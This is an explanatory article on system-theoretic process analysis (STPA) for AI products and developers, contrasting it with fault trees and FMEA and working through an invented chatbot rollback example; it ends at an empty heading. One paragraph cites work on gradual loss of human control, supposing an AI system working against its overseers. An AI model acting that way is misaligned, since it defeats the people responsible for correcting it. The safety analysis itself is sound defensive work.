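# System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for AI systems and their developers

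## Two ways of explaining accidents

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a method for working out how a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it with John Thomas, and engineers in aviation, defence and car-making now use it widely. Researchers have applied it to AI products since about 2020, and to the companies that build the most capable AI models since 2025. Its advocates believe it finds dangers that older methods miss. To judge whether they are right, readers need to know what the older methods do and how each approach explains accidents.

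Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a *loss* as any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, injury, pollution, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. For example, the engineers of a nuclear power station near a town cannot control the wind and may have no say over where the town lies, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes. The escape is the hazard, and deaths downwind are the loss. *Hazard analysis* is the systematic search for ways a system could enter a hazardous state, so that its designers can remove them or guard against them.

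### Three trees and two tables

STPA is often compared with five older methods of hazard analysis. Fault trees, event trees and bow-tie diagrams are trees, which are drawings in which events branch and combine. FMEA and HAZOP are tables that a team fills in row by row. The difference matters because many of the published comparisons are between STPA and a table, and contain little about trees.

An analyst who builds a **fault tree** starts from an unwanted event, the top event, and works backwards to its causes. The causes are joined by logic gates, where an AND gate means all of them must occur and an OR gate means any one is enough. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review of methods for nuclear instrumentation and control, gives the example of a tank with two pumps, either of which can supply enough water alone. The top event, too little water reaching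 the tank, happens only if both pumps fail, so it sits above an AND gate. Each pump has four possible causes of failure, which meet at an OR gate. Pairing one cause from each pump gives 4 × 4 = 16 "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of causes that produce the top event. If the causes are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 100, each pair has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the top event has a probability of about 0.0016.

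An **event tree** works forwards from one initiating event, such as a gas leak, through a series of questions, usually with yes-or-no answers, such as whether the alarm sounded and whether the valve closed. Each answer creates a branch, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Event Tree Analysis*, the method treats all events as independent, so analysts can miss a single cause that disables several safeguards at once.

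A **bow-tie diagram** puts the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left, usually as a fault tree, and its consequences on the right, usually as an event tree. Barriers are drawn across the lines that connect the causes to the event and the event to its consequences. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* uses the example of a fire in a ship's magazine. Anti-static precautions and the removal of ignition sources are barriers to the fire starting, while sprays, blast plates and lifeboats are barriers to its worst results. According to TUHH, the Hamburg University of Technology, Shell adopted the method in the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988.

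**FMEA**, failure mode and effects analysis, works upwards from the parts of a system. The team lists the components or functions and the ways each could fail. For example, a valve might stick open, stick shut or leak. The team records each of these failure modes in a row of a worksheet, with its causes, its effects on the larger system and possible remedies.

**HAZOP**, the hazard and operability study, came out of the chemical industry. A team divides a plant into sections and, in each section, pairs guidewords such as "no", "more" or "reverse" with parameters such as flow or pressure. For example, "more" and "pressure" give the deviation "increased pressure". The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation, checks whether existing safeguards are adequate, and records the results in a table. A study usually takes several weeks. HAZOP considers a wider range of problems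 than FMEA because it starts from any departure from intended operation, not only from broken parts. This makes it a stronger competitor to STPA than FMEA is.

### The chain of failures

According to Leveson and Thomas, all of these methods treat an accident as a chain of events, each the direct result of those before it. For example, moisture corrodes and weakens a steel tank, the tank bursts at its operating pressure, and fragments injure someone nearby. An engineer can prevent the injury by breaking the chain at any link, for instance by using thicker metal or putting a barrier between the tank and the staff. Redundancy also breaks the chain, because a second pump can take over when the first fails and keep that failure from causing further events.

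Leveson and Thomas accept that this was close enough to the truth for the electromechanical machinery of the mid-twentieth century. Parts wear out at rates engineers can measure, so it makes sense to put a probability on each link. Software does not wear out, and it does what its programmers wrote even when that is dangerous in the circumstances.

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) illustrates the problem with an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. When a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox, the computer did so. It happened to have just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so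 the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every component, including the program, had met its specification. More reliable components would not have prevented the accident, nor would a second copy of the program, because it would have frozen the same controls.

The sociologist Charles Perrow had already named such cases "system accidents" to distinguish them from accidents that begin with a broken part. People disagree about whether a careful analyst could have drawn this accident as a fault tree. Quantifying the software's part in it would have been harder. Teikari points out that software behaves deterministically, so the analyst has no failure probability to enter in the tree, and that FMEA teams generally do not know a program's failure modes. Engineers have still adapted the older methods. A Korean project used modified versions of HAZOP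 and fault trees to search for errors in the software of a digital reactor protection system. Leveson judges that no such extension has succeeded in practice.

Automation has also changed what people do. An operator who once worked a valve by hand now supervises a computer that works it, and many mistakes come from misreading what the computer is doing. In 1995 the pilots of an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, in Colombia, wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart identified by the letter R. One of them typed R into the flight computer, where that letter stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations for the keystroke, among them a crew that skipped a check, a computer display that gave no warning, gaps in the airline's training and the lack of any international standard for navigation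 data. Each is a logically complete link in the chain of events, and which one is called "the cause" depends a good deal on who is investigating.

The chain of events also has no natural beginning. The immediate trigger of the 1984 Bhopal gas leak was a maintenance worker's failure to insert a metal disk while washing pipes. But for years the company and its Indian subsidiary had been cutting staff, postponing maintenance and turning off refrigeration. Leveson judges that the plant was by then in such a state that another mistake would have set off the disaster if this one hadn't.

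### Safety as a problem of control

In the same 2004 paper, Leveson proposed an alternative called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It draws heavily on the work of the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who had described companies and governments as layers of control over dangerous work. Rasmussen still used event chains to describe the flow of events at and between those layers. Leveson also applied the idea of control to the machinery and the process of designing it.

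In STAMP, safety is an *emergent property*, meaning that it depends on how the parts of a system interact. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on its own, but cannot judge whether the valve is safe without knowing what it is connected to. The model's basic unit is the *safety constraint*, a condition that the system's behaviour must satisfy to avoid a hazard. In the English reactor, water had to flow to the condenser whenever catalyst flowed into the vessel, so the program needed a rule to open the water valve before the catalyst valve, but nobody had given it one. According to STAMP, losses occur when a system's controls fail to enforce such constraints, whether because a part broke or because working parts combined badly.

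Control works through feedback loops, and each loop has the same elements. A *controller*, which may be a person, a team, an organisation or a program, issues a *control action*, a command or decision. The action changes the *controlled process*. *Feedback* about the result returns to the controller and updates its *process model*, meaning what it takes the state of the process to be. The next action depends on that model, so a wrong model can produce a wrong action from a perfectly competent controller. Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, was one of several accidents of this kind. Operators commanded a valve to move, and their panel indicated that it had. The wiring behind the panel reported only that power had reached the valve. The operators' picture of the plant was now false, and they went on making decisions from it. (AI safety researchers also use "control" for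 safeguards against a model they do not trust. The sense here is much wider.)

A controller in one loop can be the controlled process in another. For example, a program regulates a reactor, an operator supervises the program, and managers direct the operator. Regulators oversee the company, and a legislature sets the regulators' powers and budget. Laws, policies and work instructions pass down this hierarchy, while incident reports, audits and hearings pass information back up. Analysts draw the hierarchy as a *control structure*, often with one branch for the people who develop a system and another for those who operate it. Delay matters at every level. A technical standard can take years to write and may be out of date by the time it is finished.

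*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) applies this scheme to the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. The plant's relief valves and automatic protection system all did what their designers intended. Early tests had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactor, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. Operators without the necessary experience wrote the start-up instructions, and no safety engineer reviewed them. Government inspectors mostly confirmed that the right documents existed. Each of these facts has a place in the hierarchy, but the hierarchy was not used to discover them. Most came from the Dutch Safety Board, whose investigators had written their report from what Leveson calls a failure point of view.

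Leveson states that STAMP extends the older assumptions about accidents rather than discarding them. Valves still break, and a broken valve is one way control becomes inadequate. Leveson and Thomas go further and argue that tools built on STAMP can include every result the older tools produce, because the chain-of-failures model is a subset of STAMP. But even if the model can include every broken valve, it may not lead an analyst on a deadline to list them all, as an FMEA worksheet would. Two methods put STAMP into practice. STPA takes an analyst in four steps from losses to the scenarios that could produce them, and investigators use CAST after a loss has happened.

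### The claim for AI

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology brought Leveson's lessons to an AI audience in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They were attractive because what AI developers measure doesn't match what hurts people. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that the field mistakes the reliability of a model for safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, since a high score, even on a test of "safety" or "alignment", describes only one component. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adds that existing tools examine a dataset, a model or a user's reliance on it separately, and don't examine the connections between them. When a company lets AI agents write its code, for example, the outcome also depends on the engineers who review the code, the systems that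 monitor the agents and the policies that govern both.

The claim to be tested is that STPA finds three kinds of hazard that tree-based methods miss.

- **Interactions.** Components that each work to specification can combine into a hazardous state, as in the English reactor.
- **Organisations.** Hazards can arise from management, incentives and the slow erosion of safeguards, as at Bhopal.
- **Society.** A system can do what its developers asked and still harm people because of conditions in the world around it. Kroll and colleagues cite a health-care algorithm that used past spending as a measure of medical need. Black patients in the United States have less spent on them for equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

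*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual case against tree methods. It argues that fault trees, event trees and bow-ties trace harm to the failure of individual parts and assume an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of human control over AI may lack. It rejects the two table methods, FMEA and HAZOP, for other reasons. FMEA examines components one at a time, and HAZOP presupposes a process with well-defined stages and a clear design intent, which fits poorly where an AI system may be working against its overseers. Because the objections differ, a result against FMEA or HAZOP does not settle whether the argument against trees is right.

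The part about society looks the most open to doubt of the three. STPA needs a controller, someone or something with the power to act on the process, and for many social harms it is unclear who or what that would be. The strongest version of the general claim also comes from STPA's own developers, Leveson and Thomas, who write that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the traditional methods found, and many more. Teikari, who had no part in developing STPA and thought well of it, still wanted more experience from independent users.

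## How an STPA is carried out, step by step

An STPA has four steps. The analyst names the losses and hazards to prevent, draws the control structure, and looks for commands that could lead to a hazard. Finally, the analyst works out how each of those commands could come about, or how a safe command could fail to take effect. Leveson and Thomas (2018) teach the steps in the *STPA Handbook* using the wheel brakes of an airliner. An invented example shows how the same steps apply to an AI product.

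In this made-up example, a company runs a public chatbot. Its release manager can release a new version of the AI model behind the chatbot, restrict what the live version may do, or roll back to the previous version.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

The stakeholders decide which losses count. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing everyone with a stake in the system, asking what each of them values, and restating each answer as a loss. A real company would end up with several losses, such as injuries, leaked conversations and lost revenue, and could rank them, but one is enough for the example.

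- Loss L-1: Users come to serious harm by following the chatbot's advice.
- Hazard H-1: A model in public use gives dangerous medical advice (leads to L-1).
- Safety constraint SC-1: A model in public use must not give dangerous medical advice (prevents H-1).

The analyst gets the constraint by inverting the hazard, which is mechanical, so most of the thought goes into wording the hazard. Here the hazard describes what the model tells people, because the company has some control over that but can't control whether a user believes a bad answer or has a doctor nearby.

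A hazard must be a state of the whole system that the company never wants and that would lead to a loss in the worst case. "The medical filter breaks" is a poor hazard because it names one component, and a team that started from it could overlook cases where the filter works but the advice is still dangerous. "The chatbot answers medical questions" is also poor because the company may want that, and "The chatbot behaves unsafely" is circular. The word "dangerous" in H-1 is nearly circular too, so a real team would have to define it, perhaps by counting advice as dangerous if a doctor would expect following it to cause serious injury.

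Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, which the team can split later. For example, the team might split H-1 into wrong doses and failures to send people with emergency symptoms to hospital.

Constraints can also cover what must happen once a hazard has occurred. The company adds SC-2: if a model in public use gives dangerous medical advice, the company must detect this and stop it before users come to harm. Neither constraint mentions a filter or a rollback, because a team that writes its favourite remedy into a constraint at this stage may never consider a better one.

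### Step 2: the control structure

In the company's control structure, executives stand at the top, with the safety team and the release manager below them and the model and its users at the bottom. (The "process model" in the last column is the controller's picture of what it controls, and has nothing to do with AI models.)

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Set the release policy; overrule the release manager | Weekly safety summary; usage and sales figures | How risky the live version is, and what withdrawing it would cost |
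| Safety team | Approve a release; call for a rollback | Test results before release; dashboard of sampled chats | Which dangerous answers the model gives, and how often |
| Release manager | Release; restrict; roll back | Messages from the safety team; the same dashboard; status of the servers | Which version is live, and whether it gives dangerous advice |
| Model | Answer; refuse | Users' messages | What the user is asking, and in what situation |
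| Users | Instruct the model | Answers and on-screen warnings | How far they can trust the chatbot |

Users are hard to place in the control structure because they instruct the model and its answers influence them. According to Leveson and Thomas, mistakes about who controls whom usually matter little. An analyst who draws a command as feedback will miss it in step 3, but should find the same problem in step 4, which covers missing and late feedback.

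If the design is still open, the analyst can use each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. For example, the release manager is responsible for withdrawing a version that gives dangerous medical advice, as SC-2 requires, and so has to know whether the live version is giving such advice to any user. The feedback must therefore cover all users, and the analyst can check whether the dashboard does.

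Analysts can sometimes find a fault from the drawing alone. A controller may be giving commands without the feedback it needs to choose them, or two controllers may be able to send conflicting commands with no way to settle the conflict. For organisations, Leveson adds three standard management ideas to each loop. Responsibility belongs to the controller, authority consists of the commands it can give, and accountability depends at least partly on feedback. The chatbot company's safety team is responsible for spotting dangerous advice, but its authority to stop that advice is vague because it can "call for" a rollback and nobody has written down whether that is an order.

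An arrow in the diagram means only that a command exists, not that anyone receives or obeys it. The diagram can start with just one controller, one command and the process it acts on, and one box can stand for the whole safety team until the analysis needs more detail. The company could therefore start the analysis before building the chatbot, when changes to the design are cheapest.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

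A command can lead to a hazard in four ways: the controller does not give it; the controller gives it; it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it lasts too long or stops too soon. The analyst checks each command for all four. Each unsafe control action (UCA) has five parts: the source, the type, the action, the context and a link to a hazard. For "roll back", the company's analysts might write the following.

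| | Source | Type | Action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Release manager | does not give | roll back | while the live version gives dangerous medical advice and the previous version does not | H-1 |
| UCA-2 | Release manager | gives | roll back | while the previous version gives dangerous medical advice and the live version does not | H-1 |
| UCA-3 | Release manager | gives too late | roll back | more than four hours after the live version begins to give dangerous medical advice | H-1 |
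| UCA-4 | Release manager | stops too soon | roll back | while some users still receive dangerous medical advice from the version being withdrawn | H-1 |

UCA-4 is possible only because this company's rollback moves from region to region over an hour, so the release manager could halt it halfway. If a single switch rolled back every region at once, the action would have no duration and the analysts would mark that form "not applicable". A form can also produce several entries. A rollback has settings, such as which version to restore and for which users, and each can be too small, too large or wrong. For example, the release manager might roll back the phone app but forget the website.

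The context needs the most care because it is what makes a command unsafe, and no company would build in a command that was always unsafe. It must describe the true state of the system, not what somebody believes about it. In UCA-3, the four hours run from when the live version begins to give dangerous advice. If the analysts had written "four hours after the release manager finds out", a month's delay because nobody had noticed the fault would not have counted as a late rollback. Analysts consider mistaken beliefs in step 4, as causes. Another common error is to write the outcome in place of the context, as in "rolls back too late, harming users", which leaves out the conditions needed for the next step.

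Leveson and Thomas would keep UCA-1 on the list even if a separate filter blocks medical answers, because STPA considers the worst case, in which the filter misses the answer too. The analysts then invert each entry, as they did the hazard in step 1, to get a constraint on one controller. For example, UCA-3 becomes the rule that the release manager must roll back within four hours of the live version starting to give dangerous medical advice.

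The control structure above contains ten commands, and considering each in four forms makes forty questions. If three yes-or-no conditions matter to every command, there are eight possible contexts and up to 320 questions. Many are easy to dismiss, but someone has to check each one. In the one real case for which the handbook gives a figure, an eight-person team at an aircraft manufacturer analysed a new system of robots and automated vehicles in three weeks, using about 300 hours in all. The whole group met only twice, for less than three hours each time, and the facilitator did the rest alone or with one or a few of the experts.

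Leveson and Thomas describe the four forms as "provably complete", meaning that every unsafe command falls under one of them. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't ensure that the analysts will think of the context in which a command is unsafe.

### A formal treatment of context

John Thomas tried to make the search for contexts more systematic in *Extending and automating a Systems-Theoretic hazard analysis for requirements generation and analysis*. He observed that people had been applying STPA ad hoc, and defined a mathematical structure for it. The analyst breaks each context into variables and lists every combination of their values, then decides for each combination whether giving the command leads to a hazard, and then whether withholding it does.

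Two variables are enough to show this for the rollback.

| Live version dangerous? | Previous version dangerous? | Is rolling back hazardous? | Is not rolling back hazardous? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Must roll back |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Must not roll back |
| No | No | No | No | Free to choose |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conflict |

The top two rows reproduce UCA-1 and UCA-2 as rules. A team that wrote its list from memory could easily have missed the bottom row, where both versions are dangerous and the release manager can neither roll back nor leave things alone. The company could instead use the "restrict" command to switch off medical answers until a sound version is ready. This gives a new requirement that the release manager must be able to switch off medical answers in every version the company might put into service.

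In *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, Thomas lists completeness and consistency checks among the benefits of this approach, along with requirements precise enough for a computer to execute. A consistency check can find conflicts like the one in the bottom row. However, the tables can become large. Ten yes-or-no variables give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations for a single command, and one of Thomas's reasons for formalising the method was that software tools could then do part of the work. The analyst still has to choose the variables, and any that nobody thinks of, such as "language of the conversation", will be missing from the tables.

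### Step 4: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains how a loss could occur in enough detail for someone to prevent it. One type explains why a controller would take an unsafe control action. The other explains how a hazard could arise even though the controller gave the right command, because the command didn't reach its target or had no effect.

Suppose the company releases a version on Friday morning that tells Portuguese-speaking parents to give small children adult doses of a painkiller, and only restores the previous version on Sunday. Before anything like this happens, the analysts look for ways a rollback could come so late.

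In scenario 1, the release manager has a wrong process model. The dashboard samples only English chats, and in English the new version gives sound advice. The release manager sees a low rate of dangerous answers and assumes it holds for all users. The dashboard is working exactly as its designers specified. Similarly, in the handbook's aircraft example, locked wheels produce an accurate reading of zero wheel speed while the aircraft is still sliding along the runway. Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to keep going until they reach a cause like the English-only sampling. A scenario that stopped at "the release manager thinks the model is fine" would be incomplete, because it would give the company nothing to fix.

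In scenario 2, the feedback is missing. Parents complain to customer support on Friday afternoon. The support staff apologise and close the complaints because they have no channel to the release manager. Customer support was not in the control structure, so the analysts have to go back to step 2 and add it.

In scenario 3, it is unclear who has the authority to order a rollback. On Saturday someone in the safety team sees the problem on a parents' forum and calls for a rollback. The release manager reads the message as advice and waits for an executive to decide, while the safety team assumes that the rollback has begun. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar problem in aviation. The US regulator makes the pilots and the airline's operations centre equally responsible for some decisions about a flight, and confusion over who was deciding has led to accidents.

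In scenario 4, the release manager gives the command but the servers do not carry it out. The release manager spots the problem on Friday and orders a rollback within the hour, but the servers in Brazil are undergoing maintenance, so the order waits in a queue until Sunday. The release manager's screen shows "rollback ordered", which is as misleading as the valve indicator at Three Mile Island. Late execution can also be dangerous in itself. On one military aircraft, a maintenance worker locked the bomb bay door open while he worked in its path. People in the cockpit commanded the door to close, but it stayed open. When he released the lock hours later, the door closed in response to the old command and killed him.

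Scenario 4 contains no unsafe control action, because the release manager gave the right command in time, but it still leads directly to the hazard. An analyst who studied only bad decisions would miss this scenario.

The most common mistake in this step, according to Leveson and Thomas, is to list single factors such as "dashboard fault" or "slow servers". Such a list amounts to an FMEA and hides how causes combine. For example, the English-only dashboard would matter much less if complaints reached the release manager. A fault tree could show this combination with an AND gate, but only once somebody had thought of it. If the company also cares about sabotage, the analysts ask whether an adversary could cause each scenario on purpose. For example, someone might flood the dashboard with harmless chats to hide the dangerous ones.

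Each scenario then becomes a requirement.

| Requirement | Scenario | Traces back to |
|---|---|---|
| R-1: The dashboard must sample chats in every language the chatbot offers and report each language separately. | 1 | UCA-3, H-1, L-1 |
| R-2: Customer support must pass every report of medical harm to the release manager within 30 minutes. | 2 | UCA-3, H-1, L-1 |
| R-3: The release manager must start a rollback when the safety team calls for one, without waiting for an executive. If the release manager does not respond within 15 minutes, the safety team must start it. | 3 | UCA-3, H-1, L-1 |
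| R-4: Each server must report which version it is running, and the release manager must treat a rollback as unfinished until no server runs the withdrawn version. | 4 | H-1, L-1 |

R-3 shows why the steps are rarely done once and in order. It gives the safety team a new command, which has to go through step 3 and brings the total to eleven commands and forty-four questions. As written, R-3 also conflicts with UCA-2, because it would require the release manager to restore the previous version even if that version were the dangerous one. The analysts would have to add an exception, probably one that uses "restrict".

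### Four classes of scenario

Step 4 depends more on the analyst's imagination than step 3 does. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, quotes a complaint that the process for unsafe control actions works well but the one for scenarios "feels ad-hoc". To address this, Thomas sorts scenarios into four classes by the part of the control loop that goes wrong.

In class 1, the feedback correctly shows the dangerous context, but the controller acts unsafely anyway. In class 2, the feedback does not properly show the dangerous context. Classes 3 and 4 cover the other half of the loop. In class 3, a command does not properly reach the process, and in class 4, the process receives the command but does not respond as it should. Scenario 3 belongs to class 1 because the release manager had been told about the problem. Scenarios 1 and 2 belong to class 2. Scenario 4 belongs to class 3 if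 the order never reached the Brazilian servers, and to class 4 if they received it and did not act.

Each class has a template that the analyst fills in to produce a question for people who know the system better. For example, the analyst might ask why the release manager would delay when the dashboard correctly shows dangerous advice in Portuguese. On one real project, experts answered such a question in under 15 minutes. For a more thorough analysis, Thomas has the analyst examine each part of the controller in turn: its responsibilities, decision rules, process model, interpretation of feedback, current mode of operation and any other inputs. The team also looks for broad solutions before refining the scenarios, while the design is still easy to change.

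Thomas demonstrates the classes on the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, and their sensors sent a brief signal that the computer registered as touchdown. The computer then shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The unsafe control action is "computer disables the thrusters while the lander is in the air". For Class 1, the analyst supposes that the touchdown signal correctly shows the lander to be in the air, and asks what would then stop the computer from cutting the engines. The obvious safeguard is a rule that the software must not cut them without an active landing signal. The real software had no such rule, and Thomas counts this among the causes of the crash. Because Thomas knew how the mission had ended, the example illustrates the procedure but is weaker evidence that an analyst in the 1990s would have found the gap.

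According to Thomas, the new procedure is more rigorous and repeatable and often catches flaws that nobody knew about, but it adds steps and rules and takes longer to teach. According to the MIT STAMP Workshop presentation *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), the standard keeps the four steps, requires analysts to document the results of every sub-step, and tells them to keep up with improvements to the method. The presentation gives Thomas's scenarios as an example of such an improvement.

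### Tracing and revising the analysis

The links in the tables let anyone trace a requirement back to the reason for it. R-1 exists because scenario 1 would cause UCA-3, which would lead to H-1, which could end in L-1. If an engineer later proposes to save money by sampling fewer languages, they can see from the links that R-1 guards against serious harm to users and isn't just a former colleague's preference. The links also work in the other direction. If the company ranks its losses, every requirement inherits the rank of the loss it helps to prevent, and a reviewer can start from L-1 and look for unsafe control actions that no requirement addresses.

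Leveson and Thomas hold that every planned change needs a hazard analysis. Traceability reduces the work, because the team can find the parts of the old analysis that the change affects and leave the rest alone. If the company adds Hindi, the analysts need to revisit the scenarios about feedback and check that the dashboard covers Hindi. If the company lets the chatbot order medicines, the model gains a new command, which has to go through step 3, and the stakeholders may want to add a loss in step 1. A new version of the model changes none of the boxes or arrows, but it changes which version the company would go back to, so someone has to check again whether that version is safe to restore. Leveson warns that companies too often skip their own procedures for managing change or follow them carelessly, and traceability doesn't help if the team never revisits the analysis.

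For changes that nobody planned, Leveson proposes monitoring the assumptions on which the analysis rests. The handbook's example is TCAS, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft on a collision course. Its designers assumed that for 20 years there would never be more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. Many of the system's calculations depend on that figure, so someone has to keep checking it against real traffic. Leveson and Thomas use the term *leading indicator* for a warning sign that an assumption is weakening or has broken.

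The chatbot company assumes that it can complete a rollback in four hours. That may be true at launch but no longer hold two years later, when the old version doesn't work with the company's new databases. A timed monthly rehearsal would be a good leading indicator. The company would also have to name the person who must reopen the analysis when a rehearsal takes longer than four hours.

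## The theoretical argument over control structures and fault trees

Leveson argues against fault trees mostly from how software behaves and how accidents happen, so readers can judge the argument before looking at any test of the methods.

1. Safety is an emergent property, so nobody can establish it by checking the parts of a system one at a time.
2. Software does what its programmers told it to do, so it can be dangerous without breaking.
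3. A system can therefore cause a loss while every part works as designed.
4. Fault trees, event trees and FMEA are searches for failures.
5. Analysts who rely on them will therefore miss losses in which nothing fails.

(The argument does not reach HAZOP, which starts from deviations, or FRAM, a method that studies normal variation in work.)

The claims about emergence and software are sound, and accidents like the one at the English reactor support them. Thomas gives the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 as another example. Workers on the rig followed their procedure for a pressure test and reported that the well had passed, although oil was already seeping into it. They didn't know that earlier tests had clogged a pipe, which made a key instrument reading invalid. Thomas accepts that a search for failures might have led engineers to keep the pipe clear, but it would have done little to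 fix the procedure, which needed a way to detect a clog.

The claim that fault trees only search for failures is weaker. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) distinguishes failures from faults and includes both in the tree. A relay that won't close has failed, while a relay closing at the wrong moment because of a signal from upstream is a fault. The handbook also gives an example from the American Civil War, in which General Beauregard sent an officer three successive orders by three riders. All three riders arrived, but in the wrong order, which hurt Beauregard's side even though no rider had failed. NASA's 2002 update, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, calls the method "failure-based" but lets analysts include software errors and "any other pertinent events".

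So an analyst can put a loss without failures into a fault tree. Whether the analyst would think of it is another matter.

### A rollback that works too slowly

The chatbot company from the earlier example wants to know how a dangerous model could stay in use. Its analysts draw a fault tree with that as the top event and two causes under an OR gate. The alarm that should alert the release manager misses the problem with probability 0.10, and the rollback tool is broken with probability 0.02. The company escapes only if both work, so if the two causes are independent, the probability of the top event is

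1 − 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.118.

Now suppose that the alarm and the release manager both work as intended. The dangerous advice spreads to users and harms them within an hour of the release. The alarm sounds at six hours, and the release manager promptly and correctly rolls back the release. A fault tree built only from failures has no branch for this sequence of events.

A defender of fault trees can reply that the analyst should simply add an event called "response slower than harm", which the notation allows. Vesely and colleagues even tell analysts to state what each fault is and when it occurs. An analyst who followed this instruction would reword the top event as "dangerous model still in use one hour after release", and would then have to ask how the alarm could take longer than an hour.

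The disagreement is about how much each method prompts the analyst to look for particular causes. STPA requires the analyst to check every command in the control structure against a list of possible problems, such as the command coming too late. Fault tree analysis provides no comparable list. According to Thomas, it also has no standard model of the system and no systematic way to find the causes at each level, so the analyst has to work them out mentally and uses the tree to record the result. Thomas gives two published examples of trees with missing causes. A 1983 tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system left out the possibility that the air traffic controller doesn't notice a warning. A 2008 tree for new airspace procedures left out the possibility that air traffic control never checks the difference in speed between aircraft.

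Fault trees also have no rule for when to stop tracing causes. The 1983 tree contains the event "controller believes conflict alert is a false alarm", which is hard to address without knowing why the controller would believe it. Perhaps the system had given too many false alarms before. In Thomas's experience, analysts tend to stop where the causes become complicated, and those causes are often the most important.

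However, prompting analysts to consider a problem does not ensure that they analyze it correctly. In the earlier STPA of the chatbot, the word "late" led the analysts to consider a late rollback, and they set the limit at four hours. If harm spreads in one hour, a company that always met that limit would still hurt people. To set a safe limit, the analysts also needed to know how fast harm spreads.

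### What an STPA missed

In July 2014 safety engineers argued about this on the System Safety mailing list, in a thread called *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*. ARP 4761 is the aerospace industry's guidance on safety assessment. Fabre (2014) had told the list about an MIT report that used STPA to reanalyze the guidance's own example. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) later published the comparison as *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*.

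Squair (2014) pointed out that other researchers had found problems with that example in 1999, so it did not show the guidance at its best. He still thought the MIT team was "spot on" about the guidance's focus on failure. Ladkin (2014), a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, was harsher about the traditional methods. He wrote that they had not identified the software problems behind two incidents, and never could have. In 2005 a Malaysian Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up and down without any command from its pilots, and in 2008 an Airbus A330 did the same near Learmonth, Australia, injuring people on board.

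But Ladkin thought engineers could do better by adding self-checks to the methods they had, without learning a whole new model of systems. The checks were needed because an engineer who finishes an ordinary fault tree has no technical test of whether it is complete. Ladkin's group had tried this on a pressure tank that many textbooks use as an example. They analysed the tank's control loops and converted the result into a fault tree by fixed rules. Ladkin considered this tree more complete than the one in the *Fault Tree Handbook* or Leveson's, though he was judging his own group's work. Still, the approach suggests that an analyst can use a control structure to find the causes and a tree to organise them.

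Ladkin also reported that Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, had found things that STPA missed in an example from Leveson's recent book. Ladkin (2016), in the thread *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, traces this criticism to "software hazard analysis not useful?", a message that Jackson sent to a University of York mailing list on 10 October 2010. About three weeks later, Jackson presented a formal analysis of the example at a conference, in *how to prevent disasters* (Jackson, 2010).

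The example is an interlock that should stop anyone touching a live power source behind a door. A sensor detects whether the door is closed, and a controller cuts the power when it opens. Jackson wrote down the safety requirement, the controller's rules and the assumptions about the door, the equipment and the people. Jackson then translated them into Alloy, a language that lets a computer search for sequences of events that break a requirement. The search first found a violation because Jackson had not recorded the starting conditions, such as the power being off. After Jackson added them, the search found another violation, in which the controller cuts the power too late to protect someone who opens the door and reaches in. Jackson added an assumption that nobody touches the source in the step immediately after opening the door. The computer then checked a bounded space of 2³⁶⁶ cases and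 found no more violations.

This is weaker evidence against STPA than Ladkin's summary suggests. Jackson's slides cite Leveson's book as a source for the problem but don't compare his analysis with an STPA, and they present both gaps as flaws in his own first draft. An STPA analyst should also catch the late power cut when checking for actions that come "too late". A textbook example may show little about what a full analysis would find.

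Jan Sanders, in Ladkin's group, later analysed the interlock with a third method and found features that Jackson had apparently missed. If every new analyst finds something, the change of analyst may matter as much as the method. Rae (2016), replying to Ladkin in the later thread, wanted a different kind of evidence. He argued that anyone who proposes a better technique should show that a company using it is more likely to build a better system. Rae was criticising formal methods, but STPA's advocates should provide the same evidence.

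### Feedback and gradual change

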